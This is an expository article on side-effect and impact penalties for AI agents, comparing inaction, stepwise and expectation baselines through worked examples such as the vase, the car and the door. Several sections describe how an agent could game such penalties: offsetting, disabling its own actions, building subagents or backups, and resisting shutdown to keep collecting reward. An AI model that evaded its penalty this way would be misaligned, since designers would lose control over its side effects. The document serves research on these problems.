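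*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives a formal test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the extra reward or penalty. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then scores higher than the baseline policy (for example, doing nothing). With the starting state as the baseline, removing the sushi scores higher than standing still. With an inaction baseline, standing still has a penalty of zero, which no policy can improve on, at least where outcomes don't depend on chance. The paper also proposes rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and shows that the basic version fails the test.

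These agents were far simpler than current ones. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on language-model agents usually checks for unrequested changes when evaluating an agent, rather than penalizing them in training. One evaluation, ToolEmu, replaces the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them.

### Delayed effects and open doors

The stepwise baseline passed both conveyor-belt tests, but it misses delayed effects unless the penalty also compares rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent stays idle. Rollouts create another problem. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes a car that must accelerate to reach its destination. If the car does nothing once it is moving, it runs a red light and hits a pedestrian.

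Suppose that hitting the pedestrian is a deviation of 10 and nothing else counts. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts the collision, so the agent receives a penalty of 10β. From then on, doing nothing would lead to the collision, so running the light adds no further penalty. Braking adds nothing if the measure counts only losses, and another 10β if it counts any change. In either case, preventing the collision doesn't cancel the penalty the agent has already received. Under the inaction baseline, where the car never set off, braking avoids the whole 10β.

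Opening a door to go shopping raises the same problem. In Lindner and colleagues' version, wind knocks over a vase if the door stays open. A stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, which is also offsetting, but of a desirable kind.

The designer wants the agent to close the door it opened but not to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna suggests using the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent receives some reward at every step while the vase is off the belt. The agent would then lose more reward by putting the vase back than it would avoid in penalties, provided the reward per step exceeds the penalty per step. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the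 agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. They add that some tasks have no finished state to reward, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

For tasks with occasional rewards, Krakovna also suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns one. The agent earns its reward when it takes the vase off the belt, so from then on the baseline contains a safe vase. Opening the door earns nothing, so the door is still closed in the baseline while the agent is leaving the house. The designer needs rollouts at each restart, or any damage already on its way will become part of the baseline.

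Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph and letting the agent undo anything except the effects of reaching its goal. The agent could then close the door it opened on the way to its goal, but could not break the vase, which is intact because the agent reached that goal. The proposal requires a causal graph of the environment and a task with a definite goal.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, accept some unwanted offsetting of recent changes. Their agent plans several steps ahead and compares the plan with the same number of steps of inaction. Within that period, it has a reason to close doors, and perhaps to undo some of its useful work. Offsetting old changes is more dangerous, because people will have made decisions that rely on them. For example, an AI system that cured a disease would have a reason to bring the death rate back up years later.

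### Doing nothing at the wheel

An agent driving on a winding road will soon crash if it stops steering, so a stepwise baseline with rollouts compares each of the agent's actions with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it.

That is the result if the measure counts only losses. If it counts any change, it also penalizes the agent for staying on the road. Suppose that doing nothing at any bend would cause a crash that changes the measured values by 5. After 100 bends, the total penalty for an uneventful drive is 500β. A better theory of conditionals can't fix either result, because the car really would have crashed.

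The obvious remedy is to replace the null action with a safe default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues say such a default is hard to define without referring to the particular task. Lindner and colleagues say an expert could sometimes write a safe policy by hand, but they regard the general problem as unsolved and think designers must solve it before using impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control. Marklund and colleagues attribute another baseline to Kosoy, in which the agent always delegates to a human. This would keep the car on the road if someone was ready to take the wheel.

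Rollouts also cause trouble for any action that needs a second action to complete it. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent jumps but can't prepare to land, because the rollout makes it idle as soon as it has left the ground. They suggest continuing the rollout with the agent's current policy instead.

### Limiting what one could have done

Armstrong found a different fault in penalties based on attainable utility, which measure how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goals. An agent with such a penalty can be dynamically inconsistent, meaning it would give up some reward now to restrict its later choices.

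In Armstrong's example, a robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button, and its one auxiliary goal is to reach a red button. Suppose the blue button is eight squares east of the robot, and halfway there the robot passes three squares north of the red button. Suppose also that the auxiliary reward is worth 1 if received immediately and loses 10% of its value with each step of delay. At the start, the red button is seven steps away, so the auxiliary reward is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. It rises to 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the halfway point and falls back to 0.48 at the end. The penalties add up to 0.25β as the robot approaches the red button and another 0.25β as it moves away, or 0.5β in all.

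Suppose the robot can first disable its own southward movement for 13 turns without losing any reward. It would then need three moves south, so it can't reach the red button for 16 turns, and the button is worth 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19. The robot receives a single penalty of about 0.29β for disabling its movement. It receives no more penalties as it walks to the blue button, because the wait is the same whether it moves or stands still. The robot takes the same walk as before and never intended to press the red button, but it has reduced its penalty by limiting what it *could* have done.

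Armstrong shows that the inaction and starting-state baselines also have this fault. In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, he traces it to the deviation measure. Attainable utility is the best that the agent could achieve with its available actions, so removing actions changes the measurement. The agent gains nothing by restricting itself if the penalty depends only on states of the world, as it does with Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables.

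Describing the restriction differently doesn't remove the fault. A programmer could leave "go south" on the list of actions and add a state in which it has no effect. The robot would then formally count as consistent, but it would still put itself into that state. One commenter noted that a separate program could calculate the penalty as if the robot were unrestricted. But if that program took account of restrictions, the robot might escape the penalty just by promising never to do anything with a high penalty.

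### Building another agent

An agent can also avoid a penalty by building a second agent, or subagent, to do the work. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong shows that this defeats every deviation measure with a stepwise baseline and no rollouts. Suppose a robot builds a helper and then stands still while the helper breaks a vase. The baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing at its last step. The robot did do nothing at that step, so the antecedent is true, the baseline matches the actual world, and the penalty is zero.

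The inaction baseline is more robust because it goes back to a time before the subagent existed. If the measure concerns the state of the world, the penalty counts whatever the subagent does. Relative reachability and attainable utility are harder cases because they are indexical, meaning they measure what this particular agent can achieve. According to Naiff and Goel's summary of Armstrong's findings, building a subagent doesn't get round a penalty for losing abilities, but it can get round a penalty for gaining them, because the subagent can acquire power that the original agent doesn't count as its own.

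A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that rollouts should detect the helper when the robot builds it, since the helper's later actions appear in only one of the two simulated futures. The designer could also choose auxiliary goals that any helper would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the helper was created.

One objection to rollouts is that they turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the robot builds the helper. A limit on what the robot *could* do then becomes a limit on what the helper *actually* does. In Armstrong's example, the penalty discourages the robot from gaining the ability to teleport, but the helper can gain that ability as long as it doesn't use it to press the red button. The robot is also penalized only once. If it drove a winding road itself, it would be penalized at every bend, so building a helper to drive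 may be the way to do the job with the smallest total penalty.

### When someone else would have done it

Armstrong noticed that an impact penalty fails when two AI systems have the same task and each would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each can then correctly conclude that its own actions make almost no difference, even if together they change a great deal. This resembles a case in which a second assassin had been waiting in Dallas, so that someone else would have killed Kennedy if Oswald hadn't.

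Suppose two robots are waiting to carry the box across the room. The first takes the straight path and breaks the vase. Had it stood still, the second would have taken the same path and broken the same vase, so the first robot's baseline also contains a broken vase and its penalty is zero. The second robot's penalty is zero too, because it did nothing. If the measure counts any change from the baseline, the first robot is even penalized for taking the detour, because that leaves intact a vase that would otherwise have broken. The straight path then scores 6, and the detour scores 4 − β.

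Suppose a robot breaks a vase, and a second robot has instructions to break it if the first doesn't. Every way of calculating the baseline gives a broken vase. On days when a random switch disables the first robot, the second breaks the vase. In the closest world where the first robot stands still, the second carries out its instructions. Intervening on the first robot's action gives the same result, with or without Pearl's first step of updating on what was observed. The conditional "if the first robot hadn't broken the vase, the second would have" is true, but a baseline built on it gives the first robot no penalty for breaking the vase.

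The designer could instead suppose that neither robot had acted. The baseline would then contain an unbroken vase, but someone would have to decide which agents to include. Another option is to suppose that the first robot stood still and the second did what it actually did, which was nothing. Philosophers and computer scientists who study causation use suppositions like this to explain why the first assassin caused the death even though a second was ready to kill the victim. In a penalty, however, holding other agents' behaviour fixed can give the wrong result. If a robot waters plants that a neighbour would otherwise have watered, the baseline contains dead plants, because the neighbour did not actually water them, and the living plants count as part of the robot's impact.

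An agent could also create this situation itself by building a backup that would take over its task. The backup may look harmless, because the two systems together do only what the agent would have done alone. Once the backup exists, each system's impact looks negligible, because the other would do the task without it.

### What people expected

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has suggested comparing what the agent did with what people expected it to do, rather than with inaction. In his example of traffic, a stepwise baseline compares every driver with one who has just fallen into a coma, so ordinary drivers count as having an enormous impact on each other just by staying awake. People expect others to drive normally, so on Shah's baseline normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who loses consciousness has a large one.

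Using what people expected as the baseline also helps with the case of the two robots. If people expected the box to cross the room and the vase to survive, the broken vase is a deviation, whatever the second robot would have done.

One reply was that an inaction baseline avoids the coma, since it compares the other driver with one who never left the garage. Shah answered that the roads in the baseline would then always be empty, so everyone would constantly suffer the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should start, because a human life has no equivalent of the first step in a simulated episode.

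Expectations are hard to pin down as well. The designer still has to model how the world would have gone if events had unfolded as expected, which is another counterfactual. People may disagree about what they expected, and someone surprised by another person's behaviour may also feel they should have expected it. Shah offered this baseline as an account of what people call impact, not as a penalty, and later accepted that there was no clear way to write it in code. A penalty based on it would also weaken as expectations adapted. If a robot broke a vase every day, people would come to expect it, and the penalty would disappear.

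### Alternatives the agent did not have

A designer who replaces the null action with something safer may choose an alternative that the agent could not have carried out. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, study this problem in judgements of responsibility. In one of their examples, an alarm sounds too late for a human to abort an automated process. An intervention that sets "the human aborts" to true prevents the bad outcome, so the causal model seems to show that the human could have prevented it, even though nobody in that position could have aborted in time.

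Another example is a pause switch that needs approval from three of five people. No single person can stop the system, although the causal model allows an intervention that sets "paused" to true. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore count an alternative only if the agent, or a group of agents, could have reached it through a series of available steps. Each step must be within the agent's control and permissions, given what it can observe, and uses up resources such as time or money. The causal model still determines what follows from those steps. Checking whether a suitable series exists within a given number of steps is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

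An impossible alternative matters less for a penalty than for blame. If the agent can't avoid some deviation and the measure adds deviations together, that deviation adds the same amount to every option's penalty, so the agent's choice doesn't change. But some measures have a maximum. Krakovna and colleagues tested one that rates how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the sushi task with the starting-state baseline, the agent could never get back, so the penalty stayed at 1 and the agent behaved much as it did with no penalty.
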